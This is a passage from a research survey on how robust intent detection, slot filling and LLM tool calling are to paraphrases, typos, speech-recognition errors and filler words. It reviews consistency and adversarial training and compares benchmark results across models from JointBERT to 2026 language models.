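(λ / P) × Σ over pairs [ L(I, I′) + Σ over slots L(S, S′) ]

I and I′ are the intent logits for the request and its paraphrase, and S and S′ are the logits for a matching pair of slots. L measures the distance between them, P is the number of pairs, and λ is a weight, set to 0.01. The intent part needs no human labels, so it could also use unlabelled requests. The slot part needs the position of each slot in the paraphrase, so the method takes the slot labels that occur in both versions and pairs them from left to right.

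Einolghozati and colleagues report that pairing helped on their reworded test sets. When Sengupta and colleagues added pairing to their mixture, the average gain was no higher than with the mixture alone, and the gain on ATIS was lower.

The newer version comes from Qiang and colleagues (2024), who applied it to LLaMA-7b, a language model that writes out the intent and slots as text. At each position in the output, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Call these probabilities p for the clean request and q for the edited one, and let m be their average. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

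JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p × log(p / m).

Suppose the model gives "alarm" 90% and "calendar" 10% on the clean request, but 30% and 70% on the edited one. The average is 60% and 40%, and the divergence is about 0.21. It would be 0 if the two sets of probabilities were identical and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if they did not overlap at all. The method averages this over all output positions. Paraphrases can change the length of the output, so for those it compares the average probabilities instead. The full loss is

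λ₁ × (error on the clean request) + λ₂ × (error on the edited request) + λ₃ × JS.

The first two terms are ordinary data augmentation. They are necessary because the JS term only rewards agreement between predictions, so a model that always predicted "flight" would minimize it.

The table shows the relative drop in score that remained on MASSIVE after each kind of training. "Few" means 3,000 to 6,000 added requests and "many" means about 50,000.

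| Edit and score | No edited copies | JS term only | Few copies | Many copies | Few copies and JS term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alikes, intent | 16.7% | 15.7% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Sound-alikes, slots | 40.8% | 32.8% | 18.4% | 19.7% | 15.4% |
| Synonyms, intent | 13.9% | 12.1% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Synonyms, slots | 9.7% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Paraphrases, intent | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
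| Paraphrases, slots | 16.1% | 15.1% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

On average, the full method recovered 59% of the intent drop and 69% of the slot drop. With the same few copies, plain augmentation recovered 46% and 49%, so most of the benefit comes from training on labelled edited requests, and the JS term adds a smaller but useful amount. With ten times as many copies, plain augmentation recovered 58% and 59%, so the full method's advantage is mostly that it needs less data.

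These figures probably overstate what the model learned. Qiang and colleagues made the training edits with the same three methods as the test edits, and they don't report how a model trained on one kind of edit does on another. On ATIS, training on a few edited copies eliminated the entire 18.6% slot drop from sound-alike words. The model probably learned which substitutions the pronouncing dictionary tends to produce, rather than how to handle misheard words in general.

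The paper also gives only relative drops for the retrained models, without their clean scores. A relative drop shrinks when the clean score falls, as happened in the NATURE experiment, so part of the recovery could come from lower clean scores. Even after training on paraphrases, slot F1 on paraphrased SNIPS requests was still 28% lower than on clean requests.

### Perturbing the vectors instead of the words

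Adversarial training avoids choosing any particular edit. Cao, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Joint Adversarial Training for Robust Intent Detection and Slot Filling*, leave the words alone and alter the vectors that represent them. For each training request, the method computes the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the vectors would raise the combined intent and slot loss fastest. It then moves the vectors a small fixed distance ε that way:

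perturbation = ε × g / ‖g‖

The model trains on both the original and the perturbed vectors. The method rescales all the vectors to a standard size, because otherwise the network could learn vectors so large that the perturbation hardly matters.

Slot loss usually reacts to the perturbation much more than intent loss does, which made training unstable. Cao and colleagues therefore added a balance term, the absolute difference between the relative increases in the two losses:

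| (perturbed intent loss − intent loss) / intent loss − (perturbed slot loss − slot loss) / slot loss |

In the test requests, a program had added, changed or deleted letters in a slot word, a carrier word or both. The table gives the models' average relative drop in slot F1.

| Model | ATIS: ordinary training | ATIS: adversarial | SNIPS: ordinary training | SNIPS: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
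| LSTM with max-pooling | 15.0% | 9.1% | 22.5% | 18.1% |
| BERT | 20.8% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 15.2% |

The training included no misspellings, so the LSTM's improvement on misspelled requests is generalisation. Its frame accuracy on clean requests also rose, by 4.6 points on ATIS and 5.6 on SNIPS. BERT gained much less on both clean and misspelled text. A misspelling changes which word fragments BERT receives, which is probably a much bigger change than the tiny shifts it trained on.

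### Tests that people wrote

In two studies, a group at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications tested slot filling on MultiWOZ requests from the RADDLE benchmark. Crowd workers had rewritten the requests, so no program could reproduce them exactly.

*PSSAT* trained a text generator on tweets by having it fill in hidden words and phrases. The generator then rewrote the carrier phrases of the MultiWOZ training requests without changing the slot values, and *PSSAT* kept only the rewrites that a separate tagger labelled as expected. For an LSTM model, this recovered 27.0% of the drop in slot F1, averaged over four kinds of rewriting, while the best of the simpler methods recovered 16.3%. Without the tweets, it recovered 14.8%, so the improvement seems to come from exposure to informal writing.

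In *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared many more methods on Noise-SF, a similar dataset. (This Liu is not the first author of the LAUG paper.) The table shows slot F1 for their BERT model, which scored 96.2 on clean requests.

| Added to training | Typing errors | Speech errors | Paraphrased | Wordier | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 84.4 | 87.7 |
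| Random letter edits | 78.0 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Sound-alike words | 72.3 | 85.8 | 90.2 | 82.4 | 87.5 |
| Deleted words | 68.5 | 84.5 | 90.0 | 84.5 | 88.0 |
| Synonyms | 69.6 | 84.1 | 90.2 | 84.1 | 88.2 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 68.9 | 83.8 | 90.3 | 84.5 | 87.9 |

Training on requests with letter edits helped a lot with typing errors, though the model still scored 18 points lower than on clean requests. No method helped much with requests that people had reworded, lengthened or shortened, and several lowered the model's scores on them. Deleting words at random, which should prepare a model for shortened requests, raised its score on them by 0.3 points.

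The evidence that augmentation makes slot filling robust to rewording is weak. Training on paraphrases greatly improved intent detection on ATIS, but slot F1 on human paraphrases fell by a point in the same experiments. LAUG's retraining gained less than a point on machine-generated paraphrases. Only Qiang and colleagues recovered most of the drop in slot filling performance caused by paraphrasing, and they used the same program to paraphrase the training and test data.

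Noise-SF found that plain augmentation beat both consistency penalties it tested, which seems to contradict Qiang and colleagues about consistency training. But each penalty replaced the loss on edited requests instead of being added to it. Qiang and colleagues' JS term also did poorly on its own, with average recoveries of 9% for intents and 15% for slots. Liu and colleagues add that they weighted every loss equally and that tuning might have helped the penalties.

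One of their results is relevant to fillers. They used a program to add irrelevant text to the end of SNIPS requests, which lowered an LSTM's slot F1 by 22.7 points. Training with both random letter edits and adversarial perturbation recovered 48% of that loss, although neither method adds text to the end of a request. Combining letter edits with hiding some of the word vectors recovered 25%. So models can become less sensitive to text added at the end of a request without training on such examples, at least when the baseline model is fairly weak.

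### Rewriting the request before the model reads it

In 2018, Ray and colleagues proposed changing the input instead of the model. Their system first labels a request in the usual way and takes the lower of its confidence scores for the intent and the slot tags. If that score is below 0.8, a second network rewrites the request in wording closer to the training data, and the model labels the new version.

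One version of the rewriter blanks out the carrier words on which the model's confidence was lowest and fills the gaps with more familiar ones. Another learns from pairs of training requests that have the same intent and the same set of slots. These pairs are easy to find automatically, because two such requests should mean the same thing once slot names replace the cities and dates.

The gains were small. With 3,500 training requests, the first version raised the neural network's intent accuracy on the recombined ATIS requests from 82.7% to 83.2%. With 500, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.3%. Slot F1 on the ordinary ATIS test hardly changed.

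The method can also introduce errors. In the paper's example, "i need a flight from chicago to san francisco on a thursday" could become "show me a flight from chicago to san francisco on next thursday", which narrows the date. The method also can't correct confident mistakes, because requests the model classifies with high confidence are not sent to the rewriter. For example, a model that has learned to treat "plane" as a request about aircraft may well have high confidence in that answer.

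## Are large language models less sensitive to the wording of a request?

A fine-tuned large language model from 2023 did no better overall than JointBERT on the same edited requests. JointBERT learned its task from a few thousand labelled requests, whereas large language models are trained on vastly more text, in which people say the same thing in many ways. Large language models from 2025 and 2026 handle light rephrasing well, but they still lose details when a speech recogniser garbles the words.

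### Three kinds of model on the same edits

Qiang and colleagues tested several kinds of model on their sound-alike, synonym and paraphrase edits. They trained JointBERT on each dataset in the usual way. They prompted GPT-3.5 with ten worked examples, without further training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7b, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023, by continuing its training on the labelled requests.

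A language model writes text, so it needs a way to attach a label to each word. Qiang and colleagues put a numbered marker before every word and trained the model to write each number with the word's label. In "wake me up at five am", for example, "five" has the number 4 and the label "time". The model's slot F1 on MASSIVE was 80.5 with this format, and 75.7 when it wrote only a list of labels and had to keep track of word positions itself.

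LLaMA-7b roughly matched JointBERT on unedited MASSIVE requests, with an intent accuracy of 88.0% against 89.4% and a slot F1 of 80.5 against 80.4. GPT-3.5 had an intent accuracy of 67.2% and a slot F1 of only 31.8. The table shows each model's relative drops in intent accuracy and slot F1 after the edits, in that order.

| Dataset and edit | JointBERT | GPT-3.5, ten examples | LLaMA-7b, fine-tuned |
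|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, sound-alikes | 21.5% / 47.5% | 30.6% / 35.1% | 16.7% / 40.8% |
| MASSIVE, synonyms | 13.4% / 7.5% | 16.7% / 8.3% | 13.9% / 9.7% |
| MASSIVE, paraphrases | 7.1% / 13.5% | 9.9% / 16.2% | 8.6% / 16.1% |
| ATIS, sound-alikes | 1.8% / 18.8% | 1.4% / 34.0% | 2.0% / 18.6% |
| ATIS, synonyms | 6.1% / 3.7% | 1.7% / 5.7% | 7.0% / 5.7% |
| ATIS, paraphrases | 6.8% / 13.8% | 3.4% / 9.7% | 7.9% / 14.0% |
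| SNIPS, sound-alikes | 2.6% / 18.5% | 3.4% / 17.5% | 1.4% / 19.7% |
| SNIPS, synonyms | 3.5% / 9.3% | 14.7% / 9.9% | 4.8% / 11.9% |
| SNIPS, paraphrases | 5.5% / 39.4% | 14.1% / 33.3% | 8.4% / 41.1% |

LLaMA-7b has a clear advantage over JointBERT only on the sound-alike edits of MASSIVE. On ATIS and SNIPS, sound-alikes lower both models' scores by about the same amount. On synonyms and paraphrases, LLaMA-7b's relative drop is larger in all twelve comparisons, although many of the gaps are tiny. On ATIS synonyms, for instance, the intent scores are consistent with JointBERT getting 309 of 336 requests right after the edit and LLaMA-7b getting 307.

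The table uses the paper's stated drops because two of the clean scores behind them look like misprints. One is LLaMA-7b's intent accuracy for the MASSIVE paraphrases, the probable typo mentioned earlier. The other is JointBERT's slot F1 for ATIS synonyms, which is printed as 93.18 but would have to be about 96.18 to match the stated drop.

On MASSIVE, LLaMA-7b loses an average of 13.07% of its intent accuracy and 22.20% of its slot F1 over the three edits. Qiang and colleagues present these figures as the average loss for language models in general. JointBERT loses 14.0% and 22.8% on the same edits, so the problem isn't specific to large language models. The losses also vary a lot by dataset, and on ATIS LLaMA-7b loses only 5.6% and 12.8%.

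The paper also argues that models that generate text handle varied wording better because they can produce it themselves. The synonym and paraphrase results do not support this.

GPT-3.5 is harder to judge. It had no training on ATIS requests, so it could not have learned from them that "plane" signals a question about aircraft. With ten examples, it lost only 1.7% of its intent accuracy when synonyms replaced words in ATIS requests. Without examples, it lost 7.2%, as much as the trained models. On SNIPS it lost far more intent accuracy than they did. A model with a small relative drop can still perform poorly. After sound-alike edits to MASSIVE, GPT-3.5 had the smallest relative drop in slot F1 of the three models, but its score was 20.8, against 42.3 for JointBERT and 47.0 for LLaMA-7b.

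All three models lost between 33% and 41% of their slot F1 on the SNIPS paraphrases, two to three times as much as on the MASSIVE paraphrases. The drop may be partly due to the test, since such different models lost similar amounts. A program assigned the new slot tags to the paraphrases, and SNIPS contains many titles that a paraphrasing model can easily alter.

### Forty-one prompted models

The models in that comparison are now old. In 2026, Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though the newest date from early 2025. These models are small enough for a company to run itself, with between 135 million and 9 billion parameters. On most datasets, the prompt contained a list of every possible intent, a request and an instruction to reply with one intent. Ganesh and colleagues did not fine-tune the models or test slot filling.

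SNIPS no longer separates these models, as 32 of the 41 got more than 80% of its intents right without any training on it. BLOOM-7B, an older model, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 25.0% on MASSIVE, where the best model reached 71.8%. SNIPS has seven dissimilar intents, so a model needs only a rough idea of the request's topic to choose the right one.

ATIS scores are misleading in a different way. Ganesh and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, and the models averaged 71.8%. But 74.6% of the 500 test requests they used have the intent "flight", so a program that always answered "flight" would have scored higher than that average.

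Models trained on ATIS still do better on it than prompted ones. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports an intent accuracy of 95.9% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and 84.1% for Anthropic's Claude prompted without examples. A simple classifier that gives more weight to distinctive words scored 95.2%. Claude scored lower partly because of compound labels such as "flight and airfare", which it often formed in plausible ways that did not match the official list. A high score on ATIS therefore depends partly on knowing the dataset's conventions, which a model can learn from training but not from a list of labels.

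Ganesh and colleagues then edited 500 MASSIVE requests in four ways: they made typing errors by inserting, deleting or replacing letters at random, converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation, and swapped neighbouring words. They report results for the 28 models that got more than 30% of the original requests right. Swapping words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and by 6.4 at most. Typing errors lowered it much more, and their effect varied widely. The table shows intent accuracy for three of the models. The last column is the accuracy on the original requests minus the drop.

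| Model | Clean requests | Drop in points | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |

Ganesh and colleagues point out that clean accuracy does not predict robustness, since Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean score on MASSIVE but lost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for text with many typing errors. However, that model lost less because it started from a lower clean score, and the last column shows that the two models end up only one point apart on the misspelled requests. With 500 requests, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so there is no reason to prefer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

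The DeepSeek model may have done badly partly because Ganesh and colleagues cut every answer off after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and a smaller model of the same family scored zero on MASSIVE because its reasoning used up the limit. If typing errors make the larger model reason at greater length, the limit caused part of its 25.9-point drop.

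Ganesh and colleagues generated the typing errors with a single random seed, so another draw could change the ranking of the models. The errors may also be harsher than real ones. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages. These mistakes lowered the scores of nine models by 2.3 to 4.3 points, averaged over three tasks that included intent classification and finding names in text.

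Lowercasing the requests changed the scores of all 28 models by 0.0 points. The edit probably left the requests themselves unchanged, since any real change to 500 requests should alter at least a few answers among 28 models. The MASSIVE requests that Qiang and colleagues print as examples are already in lower case, including the name in "how old is mariah carey". Removing punctuation also had almost no effect, perhaps because there was little to remove. These two results therefore don't establish that language models are unaffected by the capitals and full stops that hurt BERT models on ATIS. Testing that would require adding capitals and full stops to the requests.

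### Does robustness come with competence?

A more optimistic view is that sensitivity to wording disappears once a model has mastered a task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

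Each model answered each question in 24 settings, which combined two wordings of the instructions, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two levels of randomness in the model's output. One noise condition left the prompt unchanged, one replaced every space with something else, such as a tab, and one added a random string of 70 characters to each end of the prompt. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

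Robustness rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variance. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate, and they gave the same answer in all 24 settings on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with the result expected if errors occurred at random in each setting. A model with 96% accuracy would then get all 24 answers right on only 0.96²⁴, or about 38%, of the reviews.

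Models easily beat that baseline because their errors are rarely independent. A sarcastic review is likely to mislead a model whatever the instructions look like, and a model that always failed on the same reviews would count as perfectly robust. The close relation between accuracy and robustness is still informative, but the gap above the baseline provides little information.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that researchers can focus less on robustness, since it will improve as models do. Ganesh and colleagues found that the most accurate model on MASSIVE was among the more fragile, but this doesn't necessarily contradict that inference, because the two studies make different comparisons. Most of the variation in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study is between easy and hard datasets, while Ganesh and colleagues compare models on a single dataset. Accuracy can track robustness closely from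 one dataset to the next even if it is a poor guide to which of two similar models is more robust.

In the emergence study, for example, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger gave consistent answers on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Prompted models of this size are also far from mastering MASSIVE, so the emergence view predicts that they will be sensitive to wording on it.

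SNIPS is a better test, because models do well on it. GPT-3.5 without examples got 95.9% of the intents right on the original versions of the SNIPS synonym requests, about the same as the models' accuracy on IMDB, and 84.9% after the synonym edits. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole loss, since JointBERT still matched 95.6% of the labels on the same edited requests, though a model that ignores the changed words would match them too. Slot filling is a clearer counterexample. Fine-tuned LLaMA-7b had a slot F1 of 94.4 on the clean SNIPS requests and 55.6 on their paraphrases. Faulty tags may explain a good part of that fall, but despite the high clean score, its F1 also fell by 19.7% on sound-alikes, which keep the original tags.

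The emergence result does not carry over, probably for three reasons. A fine-tuned model can reach 95% by learning how one group of contributors phrased their requests, without mastering the task. The edits also differ, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues changed the instructions, examples and spacing around a question but did not reword the question itself. Finally, a film review has many sentences that point to the same answer, while a nine-word request may depend on one verb.

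Harmless edits still affect accuracy on harder material. Tran cites Romanou and colleagues' finding that edits lowered accuracy on exam questions by up to 12%, and that in 63% of cases a single edit reversed the ranking of two models. This fits the emergence view, because models have not mastered exam questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that their conclusions may not extend to models that use tools, as many assistants now do.

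### When the intent is the name of a tool

In tool calling, also known as function calling, a developer gives a language model a list of programs it can run. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of arguments. Asked how to get "from hotel to expo using metro", the model should write a call such as

calculate_route(origin = "hotel", target = "expo", profile = "metro").

In a tool call, the tool's name corresponds to the intent and the arguments correspond to the slots. The model doesn't have to tag every word, so it only needs to leave a closing "if you can" out of the arguments.

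*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on tool calls with 16 simulated tools. A call counted as a success only if the tool, the arguments and the final result were all correct, so the score is similar to frame accuracy. On clean requests the models averaged 97.9%.

Zheng and colleagues edited the users' requests in four ways. They rephrased a request indirectly, made it vague by omitting or blurring details, added a distracting second topic, or inserted a contradictory instruction. Each edit had light, medium and heavy versions. The table shows the percentage of successful calls for all four kinds of edit combined.

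| Model | Clean | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 87.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0 | 99.0 | 88.5 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9 | 95.3 | 83.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100.0 | 98.4 | 89.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.9 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 93.2 | 87.5 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 90.1 | 82.3 | 37.5 |

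Light edits, such as a minor rephrasing, lowered the large language models' scores by about three points on average. This is a much smaller drop than that of the joint models, whose frame accuracy on SNIPS could fall by 14 points when a program replaced a single stop word. The small drop also fits the emergence view, since the large language models had almost mastered the clean task. But the comparison with SNIPS is only rough, because the tasks given to the large language models are easier to rephrase without losing a detail than a request for a song or film title.

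The heavy edits, which halve the success rate, are harder to interpret. Each edited request keeps a designated answer, but when a request leaves out a detail or contradicts itself, a reasonable person might choose a different one. Zheng and colleagues checked whether people could recover the right answer when a tool returned incomplete results, but did not report the same check for vague requests. The scores on heavy edits therefore mix errors caused by sensitivity to wording with errors on requests that no model could be sure about. The published scores also combine the four kinds of edit, so they do not show how much harm vagueness alone caused, although distracting context did the most damage.

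In the older models, fillers and sound-alikes mostly damaged the slots and left the intent intact, whereas in *ToolRobustBench* 89.9% of the failures after edits to the request came from choosing the wrong tool. This is probably partly because some tools are very similar. A tool that estimates travel time takes the same three arguments as calculate_route, so only a few words in the request determine which one the user needs. Requests about flights, fares and aircraft in ATIS were hard to tell apart for the same reason.

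Zheng and colleagues tried to repair these errors by having GPT-5.4 mini reason step by step about the arguments. The model succeeded on 21 of 30 edited requests both with and without this reasoning, which would fit a mistake made earlier, when it chose the tool.

### Speech still costs slots

Tool calling can also make the labelling rules clearer. In *Spoken Function Calling*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests with either a traditional list of intents and slots or a set of tool definitions. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba, got 69.7% of single requests entirely right with the list and 85.7% with tool definitions. Its intent accuracy rose by less than two points, so most of the gain was in the slots.

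Some of this gain comes from using the correct slot names. For a dentist appointment on July 20th, the model wrote the correct time in the traditional format but called the slot "start_time" when the label was "time". A tool definition prevents this mistake by listing the exact names of its arguments. A user would not have noticed the mistake if the software behind the assistant accepted either name.

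Speech recognition errors still affect results when models use the tool format. The table shows intent accuracy, slot F1 and the share of requests entirely right for two models given either the correct text or a recogniser's transcript. The top two rows come from Peng and colleagues' single tool requests. The other three come from *MAC-SLU* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, who fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on commands that Chinese drivers gave to their cars. Both tests use synthetic recordings.

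| Model and test | Input | Intent | Slot F1 | Entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, tool requests | Correct text | 94.0 | 91.2 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, tool requests | Whisper transcript | 94.9 | 78.9 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, car commands | Correct text | 90.9 | 84.7 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, car commands | Paraformer transcript | 88.9 | 79.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, car commands | Whisper transcript | 82.4 | 70.6 | 35.5 |

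On the tool requests, misheard words don't harm the choice of tool but lower slot F1 by 12 points, much as they did for the smaller models that Kubis and colleagues tested in 2023. Names and numbers are affected most, and a larger language model can't recover a name that the speech recogniser has replaced with a different one. On the car commands, even transcripts from Paraformer, which got only 3.6% of the Chinese characters wrong, lowered the model's score by 13.5 points.

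Whether skipping the transcript helps depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts both text and audio, did about equally well on single tool requests from audio (65.2%) and from transcripts (63.9%). On the car commands, a fine-tuned version using audio got 55.6% entirely right, well above both systems that used transcripts. GPT-4o-Audio, OpenAI's audio model, got 80.3% of the single tool requests right from audio, nearly as many as Qwen3-32B got from correct text.

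The models scored much lower on vague spoken requests. When a request left out a detail, the model was supposed to write a placeholder in that argument so that the assistant could ask for it. GPT-4o-Audio got 36.0% of single requests of this kind right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.0%. The models often invented a value instead of writing the placeholder, which is dangerous because the assistant may act on it.

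However, the published examples suggest that the scoring is too strict. One user asks for a reminder to collect the dry cleaning on Friday, and GPT-4o-Audio sets it for midnight on a specific date. The label requires a placeholder for the whole time, even though the user named a day. Another user wants to change the destination of a train order but doesn't give its number. GPT-4o-Audio asks for the number, as a good assistant would, and the test counts this as a failure because the reply is not a function call. The test of car commands is also too strict about exact wording, marking "window" as wrong when the label is "car window".

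### Fillers, synonyms and speakos on newer models

No study seems to have rerun NATURE's filler, synonym or speako sets on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether adding "if you can" to a request still breaks slot filling in a current model. Such a test would take fairly little work, because the edits are automatic and the labels already exist.

Newer datasets contain fillers but do not measure their effect. *Spoken Function Calling* used a language model to add hesitations and self-corrections to its requests, one of which begins "Um, could I maybe". It does not compare scores on these requests with scores on versions without the hesitations. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) varies the severity of disfluencies in speech. Many speech models that coped with mild repetition, pauses or noise failed when these became severe, but the benchmark does not test slot filling.

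The closest recent evidence on slots comes from naturally unusual requests. Kuo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective Spoken Language Understanding Approach Leveraging Query-Adaptive Intent Detection*, used SLURP, the English collection from which Amazon built MASSIVE. They measured how predictable each test request was to a small language model, DistilGPT-2, using its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word | earlier words)).

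The average is over tokens, and a high value means that the model gave the wording a low probability. The 470 requests with the highest values, about 16% of the total, formed one group and the rest formed another. The table gives the share of requests with the intent and every slot correct.

| Model | Ordinary wording | Unusual wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 75.4 | 57.5 | 18.0 |
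| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 75.7 | 58.7 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, five similar examples in the prompt | 56.0 | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Speech model without a large language model | 77.6 | 65.7 | 11.9 |

Fine-tuned language models from 2025 lose 17 or 18 points on unusual wording. The speech model, an older design that takes audio and has no large language model, loses less and scores higher on both groups. Kuo and colleagues warn that the trained systems use their own evaluation settings, so small differences between rows mean little. Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's intent accuracy also fell 14 points, from 91.9% to 77.9%, so the unusual requests caused problems beyond finding slot boundaries.

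NATURE edits existing requests, but these are separate requests, and the unusual ones may be harder for reasons unrelated to phrasing, such as a rare name or missing context. People actually made these requests, so their labels don't depend on whether a program preserved the meaning. Rewriting the 470 requests in ordinary words, with the same slot values, and scoring the models again would show how much of the gap comes from wording.
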